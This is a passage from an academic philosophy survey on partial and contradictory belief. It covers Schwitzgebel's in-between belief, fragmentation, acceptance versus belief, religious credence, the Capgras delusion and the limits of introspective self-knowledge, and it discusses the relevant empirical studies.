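*Alief or belief?* (Albahari 2013) gives a more general reason to count what people judge as what they believe. It compares two visitors to the glass walkway, one calm and one with a phobia of heights. Both say the walkway is safe, draw the same conclusions from that and would bet on it. If belief explains why the calm visitor does these things, it should also explain why the phobic visitor does them, however frightened that visitor is.

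### Confidence that rises and falls

A person might also believe different things at different times. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, proposes that someone's confidence in a proposition can change sharply with her circumstances. He says this may happen in some cases, and allows that other verdicts may be right in others.

Rowbottom applies this idea to Kaipeng. Let D(p|b) be how confident Kaipeng is that p, given background information b. Let p be "death is bad" and r be "death is imminent". Suppose that D(p|r) = 0.9 and D(p|not-r) = 0.1. In the barracks, Kaipeng assumes that death is not imminent, so his confidence that death is bad is only 0.1, and he sincerely denies that it is. On the battlefield he infers that death is imminent, so his confidence rises to 0.9 and he trembles. The two conditional values have stayed the same, but a different one applies because he has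 new information. Rowbottom accepts that Kaipeng isn't ideally rational if he thinks this way, since the nearness of death is hardly evidence that it is bad.

Emotions can also change the values themselves. When a child is born, Antonio, another of Schwitzgebel's characters, feels certain that God is involved, but the idea seems foolish to him when the church gossips have invaded his house. He may have the same information about God on both occasions.

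Schwitzgebel objects that on this account we can't tell what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. Rowbottom gives the good answer that Juliet's confidence may change only when something triggers a change, such as meeting a black student, and otherwise stay steady. She can therefore have a definite belief while she mows.

Rowbottom has more trouble explaining how Juliet marks a black student's essay on racial equality, because she may undervalue the essay at the very moment she agrees with its conclusion. He suggests that her confidence in equality might be fluctuating too quickly for anyone to notice. This is hard to rule out, but the example gives no reason to think it happens. He also suggests that Juliet may be wrong about how confident she is. Her confidence then needn't shift at all, since she may always have had less of it than she thought. This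 brings his explanation closer to Hunter's.

Kaipeng would be easier to test. If his confidence has shifted as in the example, he should no longer be willing to say on the battlefield that death is not bad. If he trembles but still finds the Stoic arguments convincing as he recites them, a shift in confidence doesn't explain his trembling. The account fits Ben best, because Schwitzgebel allows that Ben may fully believe the bridge is closed when he reads the email and stop fully believing it soon afterwards.

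### Two contradictory beliefs

Brie Gertler seems to accept that such people hold both beliefs at once. Schwitzgebel suggests that she may think a person believes a proposition if they are either disposed to affirm it sincerely or generally react as if it were true. Juliet meets the first condition for equality and the second for inequality. Fred Sommers draws a related distinction. His atheist who prays in a foxhole regards "God exists" as false but takes the world to have God in it, somewhat as an animal without language takes in its surroundings.

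Schwitzgebel finds it unhelpful to say only that Juliet believes both. If someone asked whether a computer was reliable, it would be better to say when it crashes than to answer "it is reliable and unreliable." He also thinks that nobody can fully believe two contradictory propositions, because having most of the dispositions that go with one means lacking many of those that go with the other. He admits that this argument assumes his own account of belief.

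Gertler's verdict is least convincing for someone who only hesitates on the glass walkway. Albahari reports that Gertler would say this visitor believes the walkway is dangerous. But someone who believed that probably wouldn't walk out onto it, grinning despite sweaty palms.

### Neither believing nor failing to believe

Schwitzgebel proposes that Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben are all in between believing and not believing what they affirm. His argument goes roughly as follows:

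1. To believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways.
2. Excusing conditions can explain away some missing dispositions, but not all of them.
3. So a person can have part of the cluster and simply lack the rest.
4. There is no sharp line between having enough of the cluster and having too little.
5. So "believes" is a vague word, like "tall", and has borderline cases.
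6. In a borderline case, a careful speaker neither applies the word nor denies that it applies, but gives the details.
7. Juliet, Kaipeng and Ben each have a large part of the relevant cluster and lack another large part, so they are borderline cases.

A man who is five foot eleven is a borderline case of tallness, and giving his height is more informative than arguing about whether he is tall. Similarly, we can describe Villia, another of Schwitzgebel's examples, as scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A short answer may still be enough for some purposes. If we only want to predict which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say that she believes in equality, while a black student advising another about Juliet's classes can fairly say that she doesn't.

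A philosopher who rejects step 1 can still accept much of this, because a person may also only partly meet a functionalist's or an interpretationist's conditions for belief.

Ben is the hardest case for this verdict, because it seems natural to say that he knows the bridge is closed. His wife might ask why he didn't leave earlier, since he knew. Most epistemologists hold that knowing something requires believing it, in which case Ben believes it too. Schwitzgebel would rather give up that principle. He regards knowledge as a capacity and belief as a tendency, so Ben can be capable of getting the answer right without steadily tending to use that capacity. He adds that his research with Blake Myers-Schulz confirmed that others share this intuition.

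But asking people about Ben may not show whether knowledge requires belief. "Does Ben believe that the bridge is closed?" could mean "Does he have it in mind as he drives?" or "Does he still remember it?" Someone who understood the question in the first way might say no, then say that Ben knows the bridge is closed because the information is still in his memory. Those answers wouldn't commit her to the view that people can know things they don't believe. Researchers running a survey would have to make clear which question they were asking.

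### Beliefs stored in separate fragments

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that Schwitzgebel describes Juliet's behaviour without explaining it, because a list of what she tends to do leaves out what makes her do it. Similarly, saying that a glass broke because it was fragile leaves out what hit it and what it was made of.

Some philosophers defend a representational theory, on which the mind literally stores beliefs, as a computer stores data. A person's beliefs may be stored in separate fragments, which can contradict each other because the person doesn't bring them together. David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. On this account, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs in one fragment and racist beliefs in another. She uses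 the egalitarian ones when she speaks and plans, and the racist ones guide her less deliberate behaviour. Ben has stored the fact that the bridge is closed but fails to retrieve it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite a card-sorting experiment from the 1950s in support of stored representations. People told to pick out the spades and clubs were much faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions produce the same pile. The difference in performance makes sense if people represent the instructions in different forms and the negations take extra work. A dispositionalist can say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, but would still have to explain why.

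Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also discuss one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a mother who says that her son doesn't smoke marijuana but becomes suspicious when he comes home late with red eyes. She openly criticises a friend's parenting because the friend's child smokes it. They suggest that the mother activates two contradictory beliefs about her son, finds the conflict unpleasant, and relieves the discomfort by criticising her friend. This would explain why she is both suspicious of her son and harsh towards her friend.

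Schwitzgebel had already partly answered this in 2010. He argued that having a representation somewhere in the mind isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes. The rest of the mind must also use it. If the mind uses it only in some cases, the person is somewhere between believing and not believing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum themselves say that a stored belief can be more or less accessible. So both sides could agree that Juliet stores two conflicting representations, each of which affects part of her conduct, but they would still disagree about whether to call both beliefs.

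Fragments explain more than a list of dispositions only if we can tell which fragment Juliet is using in some way other than watching what she does. Otherwise, "she used the racist fragment" just means that she acted in a racist way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum make a similar complaint about philosophers who talk of fragmented belief without stored representations. Their own account makes some independent predictions. For example, someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should, other things being equal, confirm it faster than she can work out that there are fewer than 127. They would need a comparable prediction about Juliet to support their verdict on her.

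### Different verdicts for different people

Albahari rejects the assumption that one verdict must fit everyone. She proposes a test with three steps:

1. State the two conflicting propositions, P and not-P.
2. Ask which of them the person believes by the standard of considered judgment, which includes what she infers from it and would bet on.
3. Setting her reflective behaviour aside, ask how she would typically act and feel if she believed the other one. If she does act and feel that way, she probably believes it too. If her behaviour as a whole follows her judgment and is only a little shaky, the cause is probably an alief.

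The last step relies on a theory of what beliefs and aliefs are for. Albahari thinks beliefs evolved to track how things are and, with desires, to guide action, while aliefs evolved to get the body ready to react quickly. On this view, an alief can make a visitor's steps unsteady, but only a belief can keep her off the walkway altogether.

On this test, the hesitant visitor believes only that the walkway is safe, while the phobic visitor also believes that it is dangerous. Juliet has contradictory beliefs as well. Someone whose racial bias shows up only on psychological tests has an egalitarian belief and a racist alief. Albahari doesn't discuss Kaipeng, but he would probably count as having contradictory beliefs too, since he takes much the same precautions against death as people who think it is bad.

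Her verdict on absent-minded people is more complicated. She considers a man who flips a light switch although he knows the bulb has gone. He acts just as he would if he thought it worked, so by the test he seems to have contradictory beliefs. Albahari resists this conclusion because his mistake is so brief and he would correct it as soon as he noticed. She says he believes the bulb is broken and has an in-between belief that it works. Ben would presumably get a similar verdict. But if she allows that a disposition can be too weak or brief for full belief, it is hard to see why Juliet's can't be too patchy. Albahari says that Juliet is "exactly" like a convinced racist once we set aside her reflective behaviour, but crude racism upsets Juliet at once, without any reflection.

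Neil Levy describes attitudes like Juliet's bias as patchy endorsements. In his view, they have enough structure to play a part in some inferences, but they respond too unevenly to other thoughts and to evidence to be beliefs. This fits Juliet, whose bias survives arguments she accepts. But the teenager who listens only to his friends also responds unevenly to evidence, and most people would say he believes what he says about jobs. Levy would therefore need to explain how patchy a belief can be. His view fits Kaipeng badly, because Kaipeng's fear of death affects his feelings and plans much as an ordinary belief would.

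Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, suspect that some of these people's conduct has little to do with belief. A man who keeps hiring men may think that women are just as able but feel more comfortable around men. Juliet might invite only white students to special meetings because she likes them more. This would still be unjust, but it wouldn't show that she thinks black students are less intelligent. Crane and Farkas think there may be no fact about whether her dispositions amount to a belief or a preference.

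This warning is useful in real cases, since an employer's record of hiring men doesn't show why he hired them. It applies less well to Juliet as Schwitzgebel describes her. A preference for white students could explain whom she invites, and it might also affect her grading. But her surprise when a black student says something clever suggests that she expected something less clever, and an expectation is much closer to a belief than a preference is.

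### What the word "believes" is for

Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, argues that the facts about people like Juliet don't force us to use the word "believes" in one way, so we can ask which usage would do more good. His main example is Daniel, a graduate student who passionately insists that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as well-paid ones. Daniel tips low-paid workers generously and tries to be nice to them, but he comes across as condescending. He tells someone clearing tables at a diner that the job is just as valuable as writing philosophy, and neither of them is convinced. He listens more respectfully to people who look rich and cares more about their approval.

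*Intellectualists* say that Daniel believes what he sincerely endorses on reflection. L. Jonathan Cohen, for example, defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act accordingly. This fits the common assumption that people can easily know what they believe, since Daniel only has to ask himself what he thinks about low-paid workers. On a *pragmatic* view, Daniel believes that the workers deserve equal respect only if he also lives as if it were true. Schwitzgebel would say that Daniel *judges* that they do but doesn't fully believe it.

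He argues that "belief" is one of the most important words in philosophy, so it should stand for what matters most, and that how people live matters more than what they endorse when they stop to think. He adds that using the word this way keeps philosophers interested in the whole of a person's conduct and makes self-flattery harder, because Daniel has to look at how he treats people before he can decide what he believes.

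Ordinary usage supports both sides. Schwitzgebel observes that we attribute beliefs partly to report what people would say and partly to predict and explain what they do. If a friend asks Daniel whether he believes that the workers deserve equal respect, "yes" is the natural answer, and "it's complicated" would give the wrong impression. But his grandmother may ask whether he *really* believes it, given how he behaves. Schwitzgebel imagines Daniel at sixty, after years of badly paid work, saying that deep down he didn't believe it at thirty.

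An intellectualist can also argue that their view has good consequences. If Daniel's friends tell him that he believes in equal respect but isn't living up to it, they hold him to a standard he already accepts. He may take this better than being told he doesn't really believe what he says. Schwitzgebel considers this objection and finds the evidence mixed. Some research suggests that it helps to credit people with virtues they don't fully have, while other research suggests that blunt confrontation works better. He also points out that calling Daniel's state mixed is gentler than telling him he doesn't believe in equal respect at all.

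Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would reject the choice itself. They expect everyday talk about belief to be wrong often, and they look to psychology to learn what a belief is. If they are right that it is a stored representation, Daniel either has the belief or lacks it, and finding a better use for the word wouldn't change which.

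## Acceptance, religious credence and delusion

A lawyer defending a client against a fraud charge may take it as settled, for the length of the trial, that he is innocent. She tells the jury so and questions each witness on the assumption that someone else forged the accounts. But if her brother asked her at home whether to invest money with the client, she would tell him not to. Her statements in court conflict with this advice, but unlike Juliet, she decided to reason from the client's innocence in one setting and can stop doing so.

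### The lawyer and the builder

Cohen (1992), in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, distinguishes belief, which he defines as a disposition to feel that something is true, from *acceptance*. To accept a proposition is "to have or adopt a policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it. The person uses it as a premise when deciding what to do or think in a particular context, whether or not she feels that it is true. Keith Frankish, in *Mind and Supermind*, reads acceptance as a commitment to a policy of action, which people can keep without any feeling of conviction.

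Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, gives context a larger role. On his account, a person's beliefs are the default background to all her planning, but in a particular situation she may take for granted something she doesn't believe or set aside something she does. To accept a proposition in a context is to take it as given there. Practical pressures can make this reasonable in one context but not in another.

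Suppose a builder has estimates for a house that run from £200,000 to £240,000, and he thinks £215,000 is the most likely figure. Running out of money before the roof is on would be much worse than having some left over, so he plans as if the house will cost £240,000. If a friend offered him a bet on the final bill, he would name £215,000. His caution can be explained by a belief that the bill might reach £240,000, just as someone takes an umbrella because it might rain. But he also treats the higher figure as fixed and subtracts from it, without weighing the chance again every time he chooses a window or a boiler. An observer who saw only his budget would be wrong about what he expects to pay.

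Acceptance is also voluntary in a way that belief isn't. Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, says he wouldn't know how to make himself believe that Salem is the capital of Massachusetts. But the captain of a football defence can decide to accept that the other side will run through the middle, and line up his players accordingly, without feeling sure of it. This choice has limits, since the captain couldn't accept that the quarterback will take the ball and run the wrong way.

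Alston thinks someone who accepts a proposition has the usual tendencies of belief, including being surprised to learn that it is false, but doesn't tend to feel that it is true. This fits the captain better than the lawyer, because a lawyer who privately thinks her client is guilty won't be surprised if he confesses.

Alston's other main example is a philosopher who has weighed the arguments about free will and sided with the view that people's choices are free and nothing earlier determines them. She states this as her position, defends it and draws consequences from it, but the opposing arguments impress her too much for her to feel sure. Everyone in court understands that a lawyer speaks for her client, so nobody need take her statements as expressing her own beliefs. The philosopher speaks for herself, and a listener would naturally conclude that she believes what she says. She may in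 fact believe it with moderate confidence. Alston admits that on the common view beliefs come in all degrees of strength, and that he is contrasting acceptance only with firm belief. Her case is therefore weaker evidence than the lawyer's that a person can sincerely defend a view without believing it.

He uses the distinction to argue that people who don't feel sure of the basic Christian doctrines can still accept them and live a full Christian life on that basis. Their acceptance would have to apply to much more of their lives than a trial or a building project.

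### Van Leeuwen's two kinds of belief

Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, makes a broader claim that applies even to many religious people who feel quite sure. He thinks "belief" covers at least two attitudes, *factual belief* and *religious credence*, much as "jade" covers two different minerals. (Other philosophers usually use "credence" for a degree of confidence.) People can hold either attitude toward the same proposition. A student who has misread his textbook may factually believe that Mao's policies caused no famine, while a committed Maoist may hold this as a credence.

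Factual beliefs, according to Van Leeuwen, have three marks:

1. They guide action in every setting where their content matters. Someone who believes that Napoleon was French can use the information in an exam, in a game of make-believe, or to win a discount at a pizza shop that rewards trivia.
2. They govern what a person infers, even about things she only imagines. The child at Leslie's tea party relied on such a belief when she worked out which cup was empty.
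3. Contrary evidence tends to extinguish them, whether the person likes it or not, as happened to Price's motorist when he recognised the mirage.

He argues that religious credences generally lack these marks and have others. People regard acting on religious credences as virtuous. They also elaborate on them freely, as the preacher Jonathan Edwards did when he told his congregation that God was angrier with many of them than with many already in hell, which nothing in the Bible implies. Finally, people accept religious credences from figures whose authority depends on character, so a church can dismiss its pastor for an affair, though a firm is unlikely to dismiss its computer consultant for one.

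Van Leeuwen's best evidence about settings comes from Rita Astuti and Paul Harris's work with the Vezo of Madagascar. They told some people a story about a dead man that involved ritual, and told others a story that described his corpse naturalistically. They then asked whether the dead man could still see, think and so on. Those who heard the ritual story were more likely to say yes. Van Leeuwen thinks that anyone who recognises only one kind of belief must credit the Vezo with odd conditional beliefs, such as "if I am in a ritual, the ancestor can see". But if beliefs can be stored in separate fragments, as some philosophers say of Juliet, the Vezo may have two ordinary beliefs about the dead and use whichever one the story brings to mind.

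Van Leeuwen also relies on experiments by Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan in which people reported less religious belief after doing analytic tasks or looking at a picture of Rodin's *Thinker*. But Clinton Sanchez and colleagues repeated the *Thinker* experiment with many more people in 2017 and found no effect.

On inference, he cites Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, who gave people from several religions short stories in which God helps more than one person, without saying whether he does so all at once. Though these religions teach that God is everywhere and can do anything, people tended to remember him helping them one at a time. He also cites the Itza' Maya, who say that some humans turn into animals but don't worry that their pork might be a neighbour. Another case is Marcus Ross, who wrote a doctoral thesis on marine reptiles that died out 65 million years ago while professing that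 the earth is less than 10,000 years old. Ross may have accepted the geologists' dates, in Cohen's sense, in order to write the thesis. If so, the thesis doesn't show that his view of the earth's age was anything other than an ordinary belief.

The findings are also mixed on whether religious credence responds to evidence. People stopped believing in the millennium bug when computers kept working on 1 January 2000, but members of doomsday cults often become more committed after the predicted day of judgment passes. But a cult member who has given up a job and a home has a strong motive to explain the failure away, and Mele's work on self-deception shows that motives can protect ordinary beliefs too. Van Leeuwen also cites a study by Romy Sauvayre of people who left cults. For 71 per cent of them, the final stage of doubt was set off by a conflict of values, such as learning that the guru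 had behaved immorally. He takes this to show that they hadn't held their views because of evidence. But if the guru's word was their main reason for believing, learning that he is a hypocrite is evidence against those views, just as a witness's lie is a reason to doubt the rest of her testimony.

### "Think" and "believe" in five countries

If religious conviction is a separate attitude from factual belief, people who have it might distinguish the two in how they speak. Larisa Heiphetz and colleagues found that Americans prefer to say that someone "thinks" George Washington was the first president but "believes" that Jesus turned water into wine. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested whether people do the same in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, using the closest equivalents of the two verbs in each language.

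In one study, 344 people chose a verb to fill the gap in each of 25 sentences, ten of them religious and the rest about matters such as what someone's father was cooking for dinner. In another, 388 people could fill the gap with any word. In both studies, people in all five countries used "believe" or its counterpart more for religious sentences. The difference was smallest in Ghana. It measured 0.09 there in the first study and 0.27 in Thailand, on a scale where zero means that the type of sentence made no difference.

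A third study, with 328 people, kept the final sentence the same and changed the story before it. Kerry refuses aspirin for her headaches because her medical school teaches that water is the cure, while Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is the cure. Participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. They chose "believes" more often for stories like Terry's, but the difference was smaller than in the first study. It was barely statistically significant in Vanuatu and absent in the rural Ghanaian sample, though it seemed to appear in a small follow-up with Ghanaian students. Van Leeuwen and his co-authors suggest that many Ghanaians may hold their religious ideas more matter-of-factly.

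The researchers considered whether "believe" just signals that the person is unsure. They rejected this because people didn't use the word more for little-known facts than for famous ones. But someone who has learned a little-known fact, such as that bronze contains more copper than tin, may be certain of it, so the comparison doesn't rule the explanation out.

Szocik, in *A Failed Reactivation of Enlightenment Criticism of Religion by Van Leeuwen*, holds that factual and religious belief differ in content, not attitude. The aspirin stories count against a simple version of this, since both women hold the same view about aspirin. But their other beliefs differ, because Terry also thinks that prayer heals. A listener may infer from "believes" that a view comes from a church or matters to the holder's identity. A view can have both features and still guide everything its holder does, so the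 studies do not settle whether religious convictions lack the marks of factual belief.

### Believers who pay a high price

Maarten Boudry and Jerry Coyne reject the distinction and hold that religious people think gods exist in the same way that everyone thinks tables exist. The obvious evidence for their view is that people give up a great deal for their religion, sometimes even their lives.

Van Leeuwen replies, following Dennett, that this objection undermines itself. He would deny that leaves grow on plants at once if someone threatened to kill him otherwise, so he concludes that a martyr who won't deny her creed must have some other attitude to it. The contrast shows that professing the creed matters to her in a way that professing facts about leaves does not, but she may still believe it in the ordinary way. If she believes that God rewards the faithful after death, refusing is a sensible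 choice. The reply also doesn't help with parents who pray over a sick child and never call a doctor, because nobody is asking them to profess anything and they are staking their child's life on prayer.

Van Leeuwen puts people like these in a further category, *extremist credence*, which guides action everywhere and governs inference widely but still resists evidence. He suspects that nobody fully reaches it. This category makes his theory hard to refute, because a believer who ignores her creed on weekdays has a religious credence and one who never ignores it is on the way to an extremist one. He also warns that questioning people about their religion makes them feel that their identity is at stake, which activates their credences. He compares this to opening a refrigerator to see whether the light is always on. The warning is fair, but it applies to his own evidence as well as his opponents',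 so the useful observations are of people who don't know that anyone is checking.

Levy, in *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, argues that the evidence doesn't separate religious beliefs from factual ones, because beliefs about ordinary facts also drop out of use in some contexts and religious beliefs often guide behaviour across many. According to Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Levy explains such shifts by how fluent and intuitive an idea is. That would account for Barrett and Keil's results without positing a second attitude, since it is easier to picture a helper doing one thing at a time, whatever people believe about God. Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in a commentary on *Religious credence is not factual belief*, adds that a rain dance is supposed to bring rain, so evidence can count against it. Van Leeuwen himself describes a group in Papua New Guinea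 that held elaborate rituals to bring back its ancestors and broke up when they didn't come. He answers that religious ideas open to refutation tend to die out, so the ones that survive are mostly those that evidence can't refute.

In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, accepts that some people hold their religion as he describes. But the reviewer says others are true believers, who have a single picture of the world that includes God's creation and reject whatever conflicts with it. The reviewer complains that Van Leeuwen gives no systematic evidence of how common each kind is. This criticism seems right. "Religious credence" may describe some churchgoers very well, but nobody can tell from a person's creed whether she is one of them.

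A lapse in conduct doesn't settle whether someone believes what she professes. Dennett points out that people who say God is always watching do things they wouldn't do in front of their mothers. Crane and Farkas recall Alexander Bain's remark that a man can be convinced that stimulants are bad for him and go on taking them because he wants the pleasure more. Similarly, a believer may do wrong because she expects God to forgive her, or because she fears a distant judgment less than her mother's disapproval. Her lapse would count more heavily against belief if she had nothing to gain from it. For example, temptation wouldn't explain why someone who says that her grandmother hears every prayer never thinks of telling her about the new baby.

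### The husband who is an impostor

In 1923 the French psychiatrist Joseph Capgras described a woman who said that doubles had replaced members of her family. People with what is now called the Capgras delusion agree that the man in the kitchen looks exactly like their husband, but insist that he is someone else. Many patients don't show the alarm one would expect about the real husband. They never look for him or call the police, and they go on living with the supposed impostor. Eugen Bleuler had noticed something similar in patients who said they were emperors or popes but carried on doing farm work.

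Part of the cause seems to be a missing feeling. Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed in 1990 that these patients recognise faces but no longer respond emotionally to familiar ones. Most people's skin sweats slightly more when they see someone they know. Ellis, Young and their colleagues later found that the patients' skin responded no more to familiar faces than to strangers' faces. The missing response can't be the whole cause, because some people with damage to the front of the brain also lack it but don't think anyone is an impostor.

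Gregory Currie argues that the patient only imagines that her husband is an impostor and mistakes this for a belief. People can usually tell when they are making something up, because they have a sense of producing the thought themselves. If illness takes that sense away, an imagined idea can feel forced on the person, as a fact would. On this view, her false belief is about her own mind. She wrongly thinks she believes that her husband has been replaced. On Gendler's theory of self-deception, Alan makes a similar mistake.

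Currie's account explains why the idea survives every proof of the husband's identity and why the patient does so little about it. It is harder to apply to patients who do act. Philosophers often cite a man who said that his stepfather was a robot and cut off the stepfather's head to look for batteries and microfilm. He had drawn a conclusion from the delusion and acted on it. Currie can say that imagining sometimes moves people to act, as it may move a child who is pretending to be an elephant. But if imagining can lead a man to do this, a patient's inaction is weaker evidence that she is only imagining.

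Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie argue that delusions are beliefs. They say that the patient's strange experience of her husband's face gives her some ground for her claim, and that no belief produces action by itself. Lisa Bortolotti adds that ordinary beliefs are often badly supported, resistant to argument and at odds with what people do. If those faults meant that delusions were not beliefs, many superstitions and prejudices would not be beliefs either. Van Leeuwen would welcome that conclusion for some of them. Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, cites Bayne, Pacherie and Bortolotti as philosophers who dissent from the widely held view that a belief must respond to evidence.

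Their best answer to the problem of inaction is that something other than disbelief may be stopping the patient. Capgras delusion often occurs with schizophrenia, which can leave people with very little motivation. A woman who hardly gets out of bed might not search for her husband even if he had vanished. She may also have learned that nobody will help her, or that talking about impostors gets her taken to hospital. Whether these explanations work depends on the rest of her life. If she spends a morning putting up posters for a lost cat but has never asked anyone where her husband is, low motivation isn't the reason. Her feelings matter too, since fear of being taken to hospital could keep her from going to the police but wouldn't stop her from worrying about him.

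Andy Egan proposes that such patients are in a state partway between believing and imagining, with some of the effects of each. Schwitzgebel reaches a similar verdict without adding a new kind of state, since he can say that a patient, like Juliet, is in between believing and not believing. That description fits a woman who calmly says that her husband is an impostor and then asks him to pass the salt, unless illness or fear explains her calm. It fits the man who went looking for batteries much less well. Two patients can therefore have the same diagnosis and say the same thing, though perhaps only one of them believes it.

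## What people learn about their own beliefs by introspection

On Currie's theory, a woman who says that her husband is an impostor is sincere but wrong about what she believes. The argument from words rules out such a mistake because it assumes that people can reliably tell what they believe by introspection.

We usually take a sincere speaker's word about her own beliefs. Philosophers call this special standing *first-person authority*, though few of them now think that she can't be wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, perhaps the most widely accepted view is that knowledge of one's own mind is more secure than other empirical knowledge, even if it isn't absolutely certain. How far we should trust her word depends on how she finds out what she believes.

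### Answering by looking at the world

Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that people can answer a question about their beliefs without looking inward at all. In a passage that Gertler (2011) quotes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, he imagines someone asking him whether he thinks there will be a third world war. He says he must attend to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as if the question were whether there will be one. He thinks about armies and treaties, and not about himself. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of belief, because the person looks through a question about her mind to a question about the world:

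1. Someone asks her whether she believes that P.
2. She considers whether P.
3. She concludes that P.
4. She answers that she believes that P.

The last step is puzzling because, as *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) points out, political turmoil in Eastern Europe doesn't seem to be evidence of what anyone believes. In *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, Alex Byrne treats the step as an inference from "P" to "I believe that P". Nobody can reason from P in this way without already taking P to be true, so the conclusion will be correct whenever someone draws it, even though the inference looks terrible given the countless truths that any given person doesn't believe.

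In *Two Approaches to Transparency* (2011), Schwitzgebel asks what a person is judging when she answers "yes" to Evans's question about whether she thinks war is coming. She could be judging that war is coming or that she believes it is. If her judgment is about the world, her "yes, I think so" may sincerely express her opinion about war without her having discovered anything about her mind.

In either case, she learns from the procedure only what she concludes now, which is sometimes new. A woman who has never compared the ages of her dentist and her doctor can picture them both, decide that the dentist is older, and report a belief that she didn't have a minute earlier. A person could avoid reporting a new belief by relying on memory. In one of Gertler's examples, someone remembers telling a friend that morning that she expects a war, and says on that basis that she expects one. But this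 is evidence about herself that her friend also has.

The procedure can also miss a standing disposition that conflicts with the conclusion. If Juliet asks herself whether all races are equally intelligent, she will think about the research and conclude that they are. The research doesn't cover how she reacts when a black student makes a clever remark, so she would reach the same conclusion whether or not such remarks surprised her. An intellectualist would say she has found out what she believes. On Schwitzgebel's view, she has learned about only some of the relevant dispositions, and to learn about the others she needs the kind of evidence her students have.

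### Carruthers on interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers thinks people lack direct access even to their current judgments. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive...* (2011), he argues that we use a single "mindreading" faculty to work out what anyone thinks, ourselves included. This faculty receives only what the senses and imagination supply, such as sights, sounds, bodily feelings, mental images and inner speech, and never a judgment or decision itself. Suppose a woman walking home from a party hears "why did I say that?" in her head and feels her face grow warm. Her mindreading faculty interprets these as signs of regret. If she had said the words aloud and blushed, a friend could have reached the same conclusion. She knows more about herself than the friend does only because nobody else can hear her inner speech.

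Carruthers develops this theory in *The Opacity of Mind*, and a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls him Ryle's heir. Ryle had said that the ways people find out about themselves are in principle the same as the ways they find out about others.

Carruthers offers an explanation of why it doesn't feel as if we interpret ourselves. When someone else speaks, we quickly form an idea of what she thinks. If the evidence is poor or a misunderstanding would be costly, we slow down and consider other possibilities, and we notice ourselves doing it. But he suggests that the mindreading faculty contains a shortcut, the assumption that anyone who thinks she is in a certain mental state is in it. When we apply this rule to ourselves, we accept our first interpretation without checking it, so we never notice that we made one.

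Carruthers illustrates his case with experiments in which students write an essay against their own opinion, for instance in favour of higher tuition fees. Students who think they chose freely to write it usually report less opposition to higher fees afterwards, while those who think they had little choice don't. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, the students who think they chose freely play down its importance instead and go on opposing the fees as strongly as before. Carruthers infers that they feel bad about what they wrote and pick whichever answer makes them feel better. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would know they were lying, which should make them feel worse.

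These results now look much less secure. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. It was based on a 1983 study with ten people in each group. People given a free choice about writing against their own view ended up with much the same attitudes as people given little choice. Both the original claim and Carruthers's argument depend on a difference between these two groups. People who had argued against their own view did differ from people who had written a neutral essay, but they may have found some of their own arguments convincing and then reported their new opinions accurately.

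A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's essay raised a different problem. Suppose I say to myself "university fees should not be raised" and infer that I believe it. I seem to need some reason to think that my inner speech usually matches my beliefs, and I could hardly have checked this without some other access to my beliefs. Carruthers could answer that the faculty simply works this way without checking, just as a child begins to understand her mother without first checking that her mother's words match her mother's thoughts. The same commentator pointed out that first-person authority requires only that we make fewer mistakes about ourselves than about other people, so a long list of mistakes about ourselves doesn't disprove it.

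### Four pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence against introspection concerns the reasons people give for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes two studies in which passers-by in shops judged the quality of clothes. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose whatever was on the far right. With the stockings, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the question strange.

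People can also think something influenced their judgment when it did not. Nisbett and Wilson showed 90 students a short documentary, some of them while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons look for something that would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, much as an outsider would, rather than observing the actual cause. It seems plausible that a noisy saw would spoil a film, but absurd that stockings would improve from left to right. On this account, people can still be right about their reasons if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as when someone explains why she dislikes a stranger who has just punched her.

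Their evidence has limits, and they admitted several of them. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its causes. A shopper may accurately remember feeling the fabric and comparing the knit without knowing that the order of the stockings affected her choice. This is a fair defence of her memory, but it doesn't help much to explain why she chose that pair, because the order was part of the reason.

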